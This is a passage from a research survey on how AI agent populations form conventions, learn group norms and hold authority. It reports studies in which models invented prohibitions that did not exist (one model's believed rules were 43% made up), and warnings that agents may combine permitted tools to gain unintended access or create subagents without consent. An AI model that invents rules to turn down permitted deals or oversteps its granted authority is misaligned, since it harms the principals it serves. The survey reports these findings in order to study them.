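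This difficulty is less of an obstacle because a designer has to find the law only once. For agents with few options at each step, the search is also fast if the law must connect only a fixed number of destinations, the routes between them are short, and the steps are predictable. If any of these three conditions fails, the problem is hard again. Where several useful laws exist, *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) proposes preferring laws that are simpler and restrict the agents less.

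All the guarantees assume that every robot obeys, and Shoham and Tennenholtz left open what happens if some do not. Disobedience matters little in the time-zone game, where it hurts whoever disobeys, but it matters a great deal in the data-sharing game.

### Habits that spread from one meeting to the next

A designer can write rules only about things that already exist. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, imagine factory robots that must join new parts with one of two attachment widgets. Either widget works, but if robots choose different ones, their parts need a costly conversion to fit together. The widgets are newer than the robots, so the robots' designer could not have written a rule about them.

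The designer could instead have given the robots a way to learn. Under the rule that Shoham and Tennenholtz studied, an agent looks only at its own recent meetings and switches to the other option if that option earned it more in total. They proved that, in a class of games that includes matching games, the agents will almost certainly all settle on one option permanently, given enough meetings.

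They also proved that, for any such rule based on an agent's own results, the number of meetings needed for n agents to agree grows at least in proportion to n log n, partly because chance leaves some agents waiting a long time for a first meeting. By this measure, a population of 10,000 needs about 200 times as many meetings as a population of 100, but only twice as many per agent. In simulations with 100 agents and 800 meetings, or 16 per agent on average, more than 85% of the agents had agreed in 3,010 of 4,000 runs. The figure rose to 3,298 when agents forgot their past results each time they switched. Old results can mislead because the other agents have changed since.

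The results for the prisoner's dilemma were very different. With the same payoffs as in the data-sharing example, the theorem still guarantees that the agents will eventually cooperate, but in simulations they took too long to do so for most practical uses. Learning from experience therefore works well for agreeing on a time zone, but it is a poor way to get rivals to share data.

### Language models in the naming game

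In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether language-model agents would form conventions without a learning rule from a designer. They used a naming game, a standard laboratory model of how a group comes to share a word. They repeatedly drew two agents at random from a population of 24 and asked each to pick a letter from a list of ten. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five meetings and told it to maximise its own points, but did not mention that it belonged to a population. They shuffled the list for every agent at every meeting so that its order could not steer the choice.

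Agents that pick at random match one time in ten and lose an average of 35 points per meeting, while agents with a convention gain 100. Populations using three of the four models, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had agreed on a letter by the fifteenth round of pairings. Those using the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed, after a similar number of rounds, and so did populations with 26 letters to choose from.

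The agents reached a convention by copying their partners. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent that had matched in its first meeting repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that had failed to match switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. The agents did not need common knowledge in Lewis's sense, because they did not know that there was a population.

Some letters won far more often than others, although they had no meaning and each should have won equally often. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this in the two-letter game. A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third meeting the figure was 56.3%, because the model treated mirror-image memories differently. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 84.8% of the time. With the two letters exchanged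 throughout, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. M became more common with each further meeting, so agents encountered it more often and copied it more. This is collective bias, a preference that appears in the group although the model shows none when a developer tests it alone.

### How few agents it takes to overturn a convention

In the simple time-zone game, half the market has to change before anyone else wants to follow. A smaller group can be enough if its members never switch and the other agents have short memories. Suppose a quarter of a large market always uses London time, and every other agent uses whichever zone it met more often in its last five deals. By chance, about 10% of the other agents will have met London time in at least three of those deals, and they switch, which raises London time's share of the market to about 33%. After another five deals each, the share is about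 40%, then 49%, then 61%, and soon everyone has switched.

Flint Ashery and colleagues ran this kind of test on their agents, starting populations in full agreement on one letter and adding agents that always played the other. Experiments with people had suggested a tipping point of around 25%. Among the models it ranged from 2% to 67%. The lowest figure came from Llama 3 in a population of 48, where 2% is a single agent, and the highest came from Llama 2, where it took 16 committed agents out of 24. The letter that tended to win on its own was also harder to dislodge. Llama 3.1 populations that started on the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

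The spread is a concern for open systems, where an owner can cheaply start many copies of an agent and tell them all to insist on one reading of "Friday". The number of copies the owner would need depends on which model the other firms use, and the marketplace operator may not know that.

### Larger populations and later models

A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), directly tested the role of group size, using four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive. Running thousands of language-model agents would have cost too much, so the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible memory, then simulated agents that chose words according to those probabilities. The results closely matched those from checks with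 the real models.

In populations of 24, interaction could strengthen a model's individual preference, reverse it, or create one where none existed. Llama agents, for example, individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Given "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" while GPT and Llama populations settled on "his", although single agents of all four models behaved almost identically.

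As populations grew, chance had less effect on which word they settled on. With GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose with population size from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100%. Above a threshold size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. The threshold was 2 agents for one combination of model and word pair and about 10,000 for another. Large Llama populations failed to agree on two of the word pairs.

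Anagnou and Salge conclude that above the threshold the shared word is no longer a norm in their sense, because repeated runs no longer end in different places. It can still be a convention in Lewis's sense. Flint and colleagues show that in some cases the losing word would also be stable if a population started on it, so each agent still conforms because the others do. Under either definition, a trial of 20 agents before deployment can end in agreement on a word that 2,000 copies of the same agents would never choose.

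*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (May 2026) measured how strongly agents running on newer models (Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-5 mini) follow the majority opinion in groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500. The majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly in larger groups, while the models' own leaning towards one opinion tended to weaken. Larger groups were therefore at least as likely as small ones to settle on an undesirable opinion through conformity. The study supports the importance of copying, but it does not replicate the naming game, because it concerns opinions rather than coordination for points.

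In the naming-game studies, every agent ran on the same model, whereas an open market would include several. Mixed groups might converge more slowly, or they might adopt the convention of whichever model is least likely to switch. There is some evidence that different kinds of partners can build a shared language. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) had pairs play a game that required them to develop words for things. Usable vocabularies emerged between two humans, between two language models, and between a human and a model.

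### Whether the agents are only remembering

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models in the naming game may have been repeating their training data, which includes the many coordination games in the social science literature. They showed the rules of the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled, what to do after a match and how it would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Fewer, though still many, correctly predicted how the game would end. Barrie and Törnberg also argued that agreement was partly built into the simulation, because its code made agents keep only the matching word after a match.

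Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, also asked the models whether they were playing against one partner or a whole population, and every answer was one partner. That weakens the recall explanation, because the recalled advice works badly in a population. If each pair kept the first letter it matched on, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. Recall also doesn't explain why Q should lose to M, or why a settled population should adopt the convention of a stubborn minority.

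The reply successfully defends its main claim, which is about the group's behaviour. It doesn't show that the agents' initial willingness to coordinate owes nothing to training, which by its own account would be hard to test conclusively. That may not matter much for a marketplace, because the agents that firms deploy will have been trained on the same texts. If that training makes them good at matching, they will be good at it there too.

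Anagnou and Salge raise a stronger objection, which is that the experimenters gave the agents their incentives. They told the agents that a match was worth 100 points and that points were what they wanted. Theory already predicts conventions under such payoffs. A real procurement agent might have instructions to "get a good deal" and a trained tendency to be helpful to the supplier's agent, with no score for either. We can't predict from a payoff table which conventions would emerge among thousands of such agents.

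Removing the score brings back the problem that models may be recalling a known puzzle. Anagnou and Salge discuss a simulation by Takata and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4o agents, given no payoffs, visited a bar that could get too crowded and began to use shared hashtags. The prompt named the scenario, a famous puzzle called the El Farol Bar problem. Shortening the name to "Bar" did not change the behaviour, but a model could still recognise the puzzle from its structure. Anagnou and Salge suggest running matched experiments with and without explicit scores and comparing the results to find what the models themselves contribute. Until such experiments exist, the naming game is good evidence that agents can converge when matching is clearly rewarded, but weak evidence about what they would do when matching is only one of several vague aims.

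### Promises, contracts and protocols

Two agents don't have to wait for a market to converge. They can write "by 23:59 on Friday, Paris time" and earn the full value of a match on their first deal. Researchers in classical multi-agent systems, among them Munindar Singh, treated such a promise as an object with four parts: a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a result. For the delivery, it would be

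C(seller, buyer, payment received, goods arrive by 23:59 Friday Paris time).

When the buyer pays, the seller's obligation becomes unconditional. It ends when the goods arrive or the buyer releases the seller. If the deadline passes first, the seller has violated it. Both agents can determine the obligation's status from the same record of events, without knowing anything about each other's models or motives.

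An interaction protocol does this for a whole conversation by fixing which messages may follow which and what each one commits its sender to. In the Contract Net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, a manager announces a task, other agents send bids, and the manager awards the task to one of them. If the protocol makes a bid binding only after an award, a carrier can bid on five jobs without promising to do all five.

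Commitments cover only what the parties thought to mention, and the parties need a common language to make them. Bădică and colleagues note that language-model agents now mostly communicate in ordinary language, which is flexible but allows misreadings that earlier formal languages were meant to prevent. For example, two agents can both agree to finish a task "by Friday" but understand different deadlines. A contract therefore replaces some conventions but still relies on others, including conventions about what its words mean.

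An explicit clause is worth including only if it adds more to an agent's payoff than writing it takes away. In the time-zone game, if 95% of partners already use Paris time, the clause raises an agent's average payoff from 0.95 to 1, so writing it must take away less than 0.05. When the market is evenly split, the clause is worth up to 0.5. Explicit terms are most valuable in young markets and in deals where a mismatch would be unusually damaging.

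### When a published rule is better

In their 1997 paper, Shoham and Tennenholtz offer a test of whether a rule is worth accepting: it should raise the payoff that an agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In their coordination game, where a match earns 1 and a mismatch −1, a rule that everyone picks the same option raises that guarantee from −1 to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, a rule that everyone cooperates raises it from −2 to 1. Both rules pass. The paper assumes that a central authority enforces them, but only the cooperation rule needs one. Agents have no reason to break the coordination rule once they believe that the others will follow it, whereas an agent that breaks the cooperation rule while the other follows it earns 3 instead of 1. Publishing a rule is therefore enough to solve a matching problem, but a rule also needs sanctions when agents can gain by breaking it.

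Even for pure matching problems, there are good reasons not to wait for a convention to emerge. Agents learn by failing, which is tolerable when they are choosing letters but not when they are robots that might collide. The result may also matter to people outside the game, as it would if a market's agents drifted towards "his" for every unnamed manager. The operator should probably make that choice deliberately. And if one stubborn agent in 48 can change a convention, an operator that doesn't set one may be letting whoever runs the most copies of an agent decide. None of these experiments tested whether agents with a published rule in their prompts would resist such a minority, so publishing a rule may not fully protect against it.

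Emergent conventions work better when nobody knows enough to write the rule, as with the factory robots' widgets, or when conditions change faster than anyone can revise it. Shoham and Tennenholtz observe that software standards often arise this way long before regulators adopt them. An operator can similarly watch which time zone its traders settle on and then publish it. Newcomers then don't have to infer the practice from other agents' behaviour, and the traders have a text they can vote to change.

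The best way to establish a convention often depends on the setting. A firm that owns all the agents can put the time zone into every prompt, and a marketplace can require agents to accept its published page before they enter. On the open internet there is no page that everyone has agreed to read, so careful agents will have to rely on explicit clauses. UNIDROIT's default on local time combines a published rule with explicit clauses, since it fills the gaps in the firms' own contracts.

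## How a newcomer learns which rules a group enforces

A convention helps a newcomer only once the newcomer knows what it is. Suppose a market has settled on Paris time and a London firm sends in a new agent. If the agent records its first ten deadlines in London time, its records won't match those of the ten traders it dealt with. If the market also enforces its rule with sanctions, those traders may stop answering the agent's messages without telling it why. In an open system, nobody is responsible for briefing newcomers, so the group's expectations stay shared only if newcomers can work them out.

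### Detecting, attributing and adjusting

Li and colleagues describe this ability, called normative competence, as three steps. The agent must detect that others have imposed a sanction, attribute the sanction to the behaviour that caused it, and adjust what it does, including what it sanctions in others. For example, a seller's agent might send out a quote and get no reply from three buyers. It first has to recognise that the silence is a response to its conduct, not a network fault, and then find the cause, which might be the price or the missing time zone. If it lowers the price and adds the time zone together, the replies will return, but it won't know which change worked and may go on selling too cheaply for months.

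Newcomers have difficulty telling which rule a sanction enforces because people seldom explain their sanctions. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) notes that human groups mostly sanction people through silence, avoidance and exclusion, and that online communities often remove a post without giving a reason.

### A debate with a hidden entry rule

Wynn and colleagues used this kind of silence in an experiment. Three agents discuss questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice problems. Two of them, the background agents, know a rule and always follow it, for example that every message must include a smiley. Nobody tells the third agent, the newcomer, the rule. If its latest message complies, it can read the others' reasoning, which improves its answers. Otherwise it receives only the words "No response." Each run has 50 questions with three rounds of discussion.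 The newcomer mostly watches at first and mostly takes part later.

The 48 rules are deliberately arbitrary, because a model that follows a sensible rule may have learned it in training. Some rules concern format, such as writing fewer than 30 words, and others require invented words, such as "drendal" in place of "and". No training text recommends "drendal", so a newcomer that uses it must have picked it up from the group. This inference is weaker for a few of the rules, such as opening with "Great question!", which chatbots tend to do anyway.

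In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates. Its accuracy stayed below 30%, well short of what it achieved when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally. Even with Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, this version largely failed to follow the rules. However, the newcomer's instructions never mentioned a rule and only told it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others were unwilling to engage. The result shows that the models didn't recognise the silence as a sanction, but it doesn't show how well they would have done if told to look for a rule.

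The researchers then added a normative module, a component that rewrites the newcomer's draft before the newcomer sends it. The module can run on a different model. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit makes the draft resemble the messages in past transcripts, without stating any rule.
- Infer + Edit first writes down a rule that would explain the background agents' messages, then applies it.
- The contrastive module also looks at messages that met with refusal and searches for what separates them from the accepted ones.
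- The theory-of-mind module keeps a running estimate of what each background agent believes the rule to be.

The modules raised rule-following a great deal, though much depended on the model inside. Gemma 4 31B followed the rule 69% of the time on average, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 Nano. Direct Edit was the best design, at 61%. The type of rule mattered as much as the model:

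| What the rule requires | Example | Average rate of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | Include a check mark | 61% |
| Put an invented word in a set place | Begin with "gramblix" | About 45% |
| Use a word at least so many times | "result" at least twice | 42% |
| Control the whole message | Fewer than 30 words | 32% |
| Replace one word with another throughout | "drendal" for "and" | 30% |
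| Use a word an exact number of times | "true" exactly twice | 17% |

Some of the low scores have causes other than a failure to learn. An agent may know that "true" must appear exactly twice and still miscount. Some of the prompts also made the rules harder to learn or follow. The theory-of-mind module was told to ignore differences in length, so it was unlikely to discover a word limit, and the contrastive module had to write plain text without special characters, although many rules required a symbol. The paper also gives two sets of figures for individual rules (79% and 55% for the check mark), so only the broad ranking is reliable.

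One result suggests that the agents were not learning rules as such. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit opened messages with the word the group required 62% of the time when that word was "gramblix", but less than 2% of the time when it was "zorbax". An agent that had learned the rule "begin with this word" should follow it about equally well for either word.

### Copying habits along with the rule

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual background agents personal habits that nobody enforced, such as using a particular word. The newcomers copied these habits too, and the models that followed the true rule most often also tended to copy the most. In one run the rule was to include a lightning bolt, but the theory-of-mind module treated the bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required in every message. The two modules that took account of refusals copied somewhat less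 than the others.

Copying everything can be sensible. A new employee who can't tell which office habits matter loses little by adopting them all. Children also copy pointless actions because they take them for norms, but they copy less when it puts them at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore made copying a disadvantage by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving the background agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. They told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. A selective learner would skip the sonnet and keep following the rule. Instead, accuracy and rule-following fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. For Gemma 4 31B, both fell by more than half.

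This is good evidence that these agents fail at attribution, although the theory-of-mind module received the background agents' messages without author labels, which makes one agent's habit harder to distinguish from a group rule. The models were also fairly small. The newcomer ran on Gemma-3 4B, the background agents on GPT-5 Nano and the best module on Gemma 4 31B. Claude Sonnet was used only in the memory-only version, so the copying result doesn't directly extend to the strongest models.

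### Stronger models in a simulated café

In *NormGym*, Li and colleagues put stronger models in the newcomer's position. The newcomer shares a small grid with five to nine scripted agents and has two errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The 50 hidden rules govern, for example, which door to use, when to move, how to queue and who may sit where. At least one scripted agent ignores the rule, so the newcomer has violations to watch. A red X immediately marks any agent that breaks the rule, which makes sanctions much easier to detect than in the debate.

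The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule and writes down its current belief about it along the way. It then uses its final belief, which it can no longer revise, in three new test episodes in the same café and three in another building. The researchers arranged each test so that the shortest route breaks the rule. The newcomer passes a test only if it finishes both errands without a violation.

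In the café, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. None of the four small open models exceeded 4%. Opus 5 had little trouble with the errands themselves, achieving 95.7% of its goals when violations didn't count. It also did nearly as well in unfamiliar buildings (51.3%), so what it learned didn't depend on one floor plan. Human participants scored 88%, but that figure uses the best performance on each of 25 rules, so it shows that people can solve the tests but doesn't measure how well a typical person would do.

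The models learned mainly by breaking the rule themselves. Their beliefs became more accurate after their own violations, less so after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after watching agents comply. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, came to believe that agents must not come within six cells of anyone from another social group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without penalty, but Sol gave up the belief only after it was sanctioned itself. Its memory covered only the last ten steps, but those would still have included about thirty counterexamples on average.

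The set-up may have contributed to this pattern, because the prompt points out sanctions against the newcomer, while sanctions against other agents appear only as marks in the picture. Each violation in *NormGym* loses the newcomer 20 points and each completed errand earns 10, so one violation cancels out two errands. Weaker newcomers also lengthened the routes of everyone around them. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a trading agent might have to lose several partners before it found out what they objected to, even if it could have watched them drop another agent for the same thing.

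Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. Its accuracy at judging whether a move broke an unseen rule rose from 53% to 80%. But in the full test, its success rate rose from zero to at most 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

### Where the two experiments differ

The studies agree that agents struggle to isolate what a group enforces, but they differ on whether agents simply copy what others do. Li and colleagues retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight rules it had mastered, this time giving all the scripted agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. Sol still succeeded every time on six of the rules and never mistook the habit for the rule. It did worse on the other two, which concerned forbidden doors, and in one of these cases it took the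 pauses as evidence of queueing etiquette.

That is better than anything in the debate experiment, but Sol had an easy selection of rules. Across all 50 rules, many of the models' final beliefs included rules that didn't exist. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's beliefs, 43% were made up. For example, it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a compulsory exit route and areas to keep out of. Imaginary prohibitions do limited damage on a small grid, but a purchasing agent with a long list of them would turn down good deals.

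Sol may have copied less because it is a stronger model, or because a red X is a clearer signal than silence. Running the same models in both environments would help separate these explanations. For now, the evidence supports the claim that small and medium-sized models copy indiscriminately, while stronger ones copy less but still invent rules. This is narrower than the claim Wynn and colleagues make about language models in general.

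### Why a group might want silly rules

Both experiments use arbitrary rules to exclude prior knowledge, but such rules may also be useful to the groups that have them. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule silly if nobody gains directly when others follow it. A dress code is silly in this sense because nobody is materially worse off when someone breaks it, unlike a speed limit, which protects people. Their main example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, among whom all but one of the men use only dark feathers on their arrows. People mock the man who uses bright feathers, although the colour presumably makes no difference to the hunt.

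Members of a group need to know whether others will step in if someone cheats them. Waiting for a serious offence to find out is risky. A dress code comes up every day, so members can learn with little risk, from how others react to violations, whether the group still enforces its rules at all.

The paper turns this into a model that builds on Hadfield and Weingast's account of collective punishment. Each meeting involves a victim, a bystander and a potential offender, who complies only if the bystander is the kind of member who punishes. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. If θ is the share of punishers, the victim's expected gain is

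θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1,

so membership is worthwhile only if more than half the members punish.

Members know the rules but not θ, the share of punishers in the group. A member whose past experience amounts to α punishers and β non-punishers estimates θ as α / (α + β). With α = 30 and β = 20, the estimate is 0.6, and meeting one more non-punisher lowers it only to 0.59. After some upheaval, a member may have much less experience to rely on, say α = 1.2 and β = 0.8. The estimate is again 0.6, but meeting one more non-punisher lowers it to 0.4, and the member may leave a group that was worth staying in. Meetings under silly rules give members more observations with little at stake, since the only loss is a small amount c that punishers give up to show they are willing to punish.

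Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members, 60% of them punishers, whose confidence had just collapsed in this way. When nine in ten meetings concerned silly rules and c was low, about 75% of groups survived for 250 periods, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When only 40% of members were punishers, the groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which was better for their members because being in the group now left them worse off.

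Silly rules are a waste when members already know how reliable the group is. If there are nine silly meetings for every important one, a punisher loses c ten times per important meeting, or 0.2 in total when c is 0.02. A member who is the victim half the time gains an average of 0.1 per important meeting when θ is 0.6. In the simulations, groups with this many silly rules and this value of c collapsed quickly.

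Members of these simulated groups never had to learn how to comply or punish. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020, published in a journal in 2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested agents that had to learn both from scratch by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. In each population of 12, eight agents at a time collected berries of 24 colours. One colour was poisonous, and after 100 steps the poison cut the value of each further berry from 4 points to 1. Agents could also zap one another, in which case the attacker lost 20 points and the target lost 35.

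Without any rule, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because the harm came too long after they ate it. In a second condition, eating the berry made an agent appear a different colour to the others, and any agent that zapped a marked one received a net reward of 15. The agents became good at punishing before they began to avoid the berry. In a third condition, a harmless berry was also taboo. These agents ate less poison than those with one taboo and were less likely to go back to zapping innocent agents, probably because the second taboo gave them more chances to learn what a violation looks like and what follows it.

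The group earned more with the second taboo only in the middle of training. The advantage had gone by the end, perhaps because enforcing a pointless rule permanently reduces what agents earn. The researchers built in the marks and the reward for punishing, so the study doesn't explain why agents would enforce anything without a reward. Li and colleagues cite a later model that is closer to the newcomer's problem. In this 2024 model by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, agents use Bayesian reasoning to infer a group's rules from other agents' behaviour and violations. Language models did poorly at this kind of learning from observation.

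A marketplace could adopt a silly rule on purpose, for example by requiring every quote to begin with a reference code and having traders ignore quotes without one. A public log of past sanctions would probably work better, since it shows how often traders punish serious violations without wasting anyone's time. Silly rules seem most useful where nobody keeps such a log or where traders don't trust whoever keeps it. They also create a risk for agents that can't tell them from important rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such an agent, when it can't comply with every rule, will cut back on all of them equally instead of dropping the silly ones first.

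### Publishing the rules instead

Because rules are hard to infer, a group could publish them in a form that software can read. In *NormGym*, telling GPT-5.6 Sol the rule raised its success rate in the café from 44.0% to 90.7%. Most of the difficulty was in finding the rule, and publishing it removes that difficulty. For any rule that somebody can state in advance, publishing is much more reliable than waiting for newcomers to become better observers.

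Publishing rules works less well for cases the text doesn't cover. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites Anthropic's guidance for its models, which acknowledges that clear rules are predictable but "fail to anticipate every situation". *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a sign reading "emergency vehicles only", which may serve no purpose once the emergency is over. People usually see this, but an agent that knows only the wording may not. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object more generally to storing norms as plain text, because plain text lacks the structure needed to reason about them reliably. One failure they list is an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur. They favour representations that include the reasons behind a norm, but concede that these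 are still mostly theoretical.

A published list also doesn't show which rules the group enforces. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that the rules enforced in practice can easily differ from the announced ones. Suppose a marketplace's page gives sellers 24 hours to answer a query, but buyers drop anyone who takes more than two hours. A newcomer that relies on the page will lose its customers without knowing why. Newcomers also sometimes spend money complying with a rule that everyone else has abandoned.

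A marketplace operator could close much of this gap by requiring every refusal to cite the rule behind it. The newcomer would then not have to infer which rule prompted the refusal, the step that caused the most trouble in the debate experiment. However, neither study tested sanctions with explanations, and traders might cite a respectable rule to hide a private grudge. In an open environment nobody can impose such a requirement, so agents there will still have to infer the rules from unexplained refusals.

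## Authority: who may decide, instruct and commit others

A newcomer can know every rule of a market and still lack the authority to use them. Suppose the three firms in the late-delivery dispute have agreed that "Friday" meant Paris time, so the goods that arrived at 00:40 on Saturday were late. The contract lets the buyer cancel a late order, and the buyer's agent tells the seller that the order is cancelled. Before the seller's agent sends a lorry to collect the goods, it needs to know whether the buyer's agent had the authority to cancel on the buyer's behalf.

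### Ability, permission and power

Whether an agent may decide, instruct or commit others depends on its ability, permission and institutional power, which are easy to confuse. An agent has the ability to do something, such as send a message, if it can do it in practice. It has permission if the rules that bind it allow the action. It has institutional power if its action changes what the group officially treats as true, for example that an order is cancelled or a bid has been made.

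Artikis, Sergot and Pitt, in *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, give the example of a chair who closes a meeting by banging a wooden mallet on the table. Anyone in the room can bang the table, but the meeting closes only if the person who does it has the power to close it. Banging the table and closing the meeting are therefore two acts, and the rules of the meeting connect them. The analysis comes from Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, who in 1996 described institutional power as a case of one thing counting as another. In their notation,

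A ⇒ₛ B

means that A counts as B in institution s. In the marketplace, A could be "the buyer's registered agent sends a cancellation notice after the deadline and before the buyer accepts the goods", and B "the buyer cancels the order". If the notice comes from another of the buyer's agents, one that only tracks shipments, the condition in A fails and the order stands. Artikis and colleagues call such an act invalid.

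Permission is a separate question. The buyer's firm may have told its registered agent to get a manager's approval before cancelling anything worth more than €5,000. If the agent cancels an €8,000 order without asking, it breaks its instructions, but the order is still cancelled, because the marketplace's rule doesn't require approval. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) makes the general point that an agent without permission may still have the power. The possible combinations lead to different results:

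| Can the agent send the notice? | Does its firm permit it? | Does it have the power to cancel? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The order is cancelled |
| Yes | No | Yes | The order is cancelled, and the agent has broken its instructions |
| Yes | Yes | No | The order stands, although the agent did as its firm wished |
| No | Yes | Yes | The order stands unless someone else with the power cancels it |

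Besides penalising or blocking unapproved cancellations, a designer can change the rule so that a cancellation notice has no effect without a manager's approval. This protects the buyer even if an unapproved notice reaches the seller, but only if the seller can check whether a manager approved it.

Software often blurs these distinctions. A system that checks only whether an agent has a working password treats ability as authority. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents with permission to use certain tools may combine them to gain access that the designers never intended. It cites as an example a July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

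### Roles and hierarchies

Institutions usually attach powers to roles, so they don't have to grant those powers again each time an agent is replaced. A role is a position with its own goals, duties and powers, whoever fills it. If the buyer's purchasing agent crashes, another agent can take over the role without changing the contract with the seller.

Classical multi-agent researchers developed detailed models of such organisations, including MOISE+, which Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier introduced in 2002. MOISE+ describes an organisation in three parts. The structural part lists the roles and the links between them, including which role has authority over which. The functional part breaks the organisation's goals into smaller ones and groups these into missions. The third part specifies which missions each role may or must take on. The designer also declares which roles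 one agent can hold at the same time. In the buyer's firm, barring any agent from being both "purchaser" and "approver" would prevent it from approving its own orders.

OperA, which Virginia Dignum presented in 2004, adds three ways for work to pass between roles. In a hierarchy, one role assigns a task to another. In a market, agents bid for tasks, and in a network, either side can ask and the other can refuse. The buyer's purchasing agent could assign a task to the firm's own tracking agent but could only ask the carrier's agent for help. An agent takes on a role in OperA by agreeing to a contract, which suits open systems because the agents that join them may have their own aims.

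These models specify who must do what more clearly than whose acts have official effects. Marino and colleagues complain that the frameworks still under active development, including one that Hübner and Boissier helped to design, concentrate on obligations and neglect power. Developers of language-model teams face a simpler form of this problem. They can write "you are the manager" in an agent's prompt, but this gives the agent no authority unless the other agents are instructed to accept its decisions or the surrounding software puts those decisions into effect.

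### Passing authority down a chain

Principals can't spell out everything an agent may do. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform. The instruction leaves open which platform the agent may use, what it may sell and how it may advertise. Agency law, the body of law on people who act for others, deals with such gaps through implied authority, which covers whatever the agent can reasonably understand its principal to want.

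Desai and Riedl's *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with an assistant who has to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services that cost $100 and $75. This is probably within the assistant's authority, because the matter is urgent and the employer set no limit. In Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a similar example has the employer set a limit of $100, and an assistant who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50. That threat does not deter software, which has no money of its own. It is also hard to say what an AI agent "reasonably understands". Kolt suggests training agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals so that they ask more often, but every question takes some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

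The difficulties grow when an agent passes work to others. Under the common law, an agent can usually appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes, from something the principal said or did, that the principal consents, or if an emergency requires action and it can't reach the principal. Kolt observes that even AutoGPT, an early and rudimentary AI agent, could create further agents to help with its tasks. Unless the principal sets a rule, an AI agent might therefore delegate when a human agent would have had to ask first.

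Delegated authority should be no wider than the authority it comes from. For scope, this means that an agent that may buy only steel can't authorise a subagent to buy copper. Spending limits need more care. Suppose the buyer's agent may spend €10,000 and allows each of three subagents to spend €5,000. Each limit is lower than the agent's own, but together the subagents can spend €15,000. If the agent's budget is B and its subagents' limits are b₁ to bₙ, it has to ensure that

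b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B,

or make all of them draw on one shared account. Delegation can also give away information. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, warn that a human agent may recognise which tasks are too sensitive to pass on, whereas an AI agent may not without clear instructions. A subagent that negotiates the price of steel, for instance, might learn the most that the buyer is willing to pay.

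Delegated authority should also end no later than the authority it comes from. An expiry date can end it automatically, but revoking authority early is harder. Marino and colleagues study this problem using an invented case in which an owner entrusts goods to a broker, who may sell them for the owner. If the broker goes bankrupt, its power to sell ends and a creditor may seize the goods. They model the process as a Petri net, a diagram in which an action becomes possible when certain tokens are in place, and the action may use up some of those tokens.

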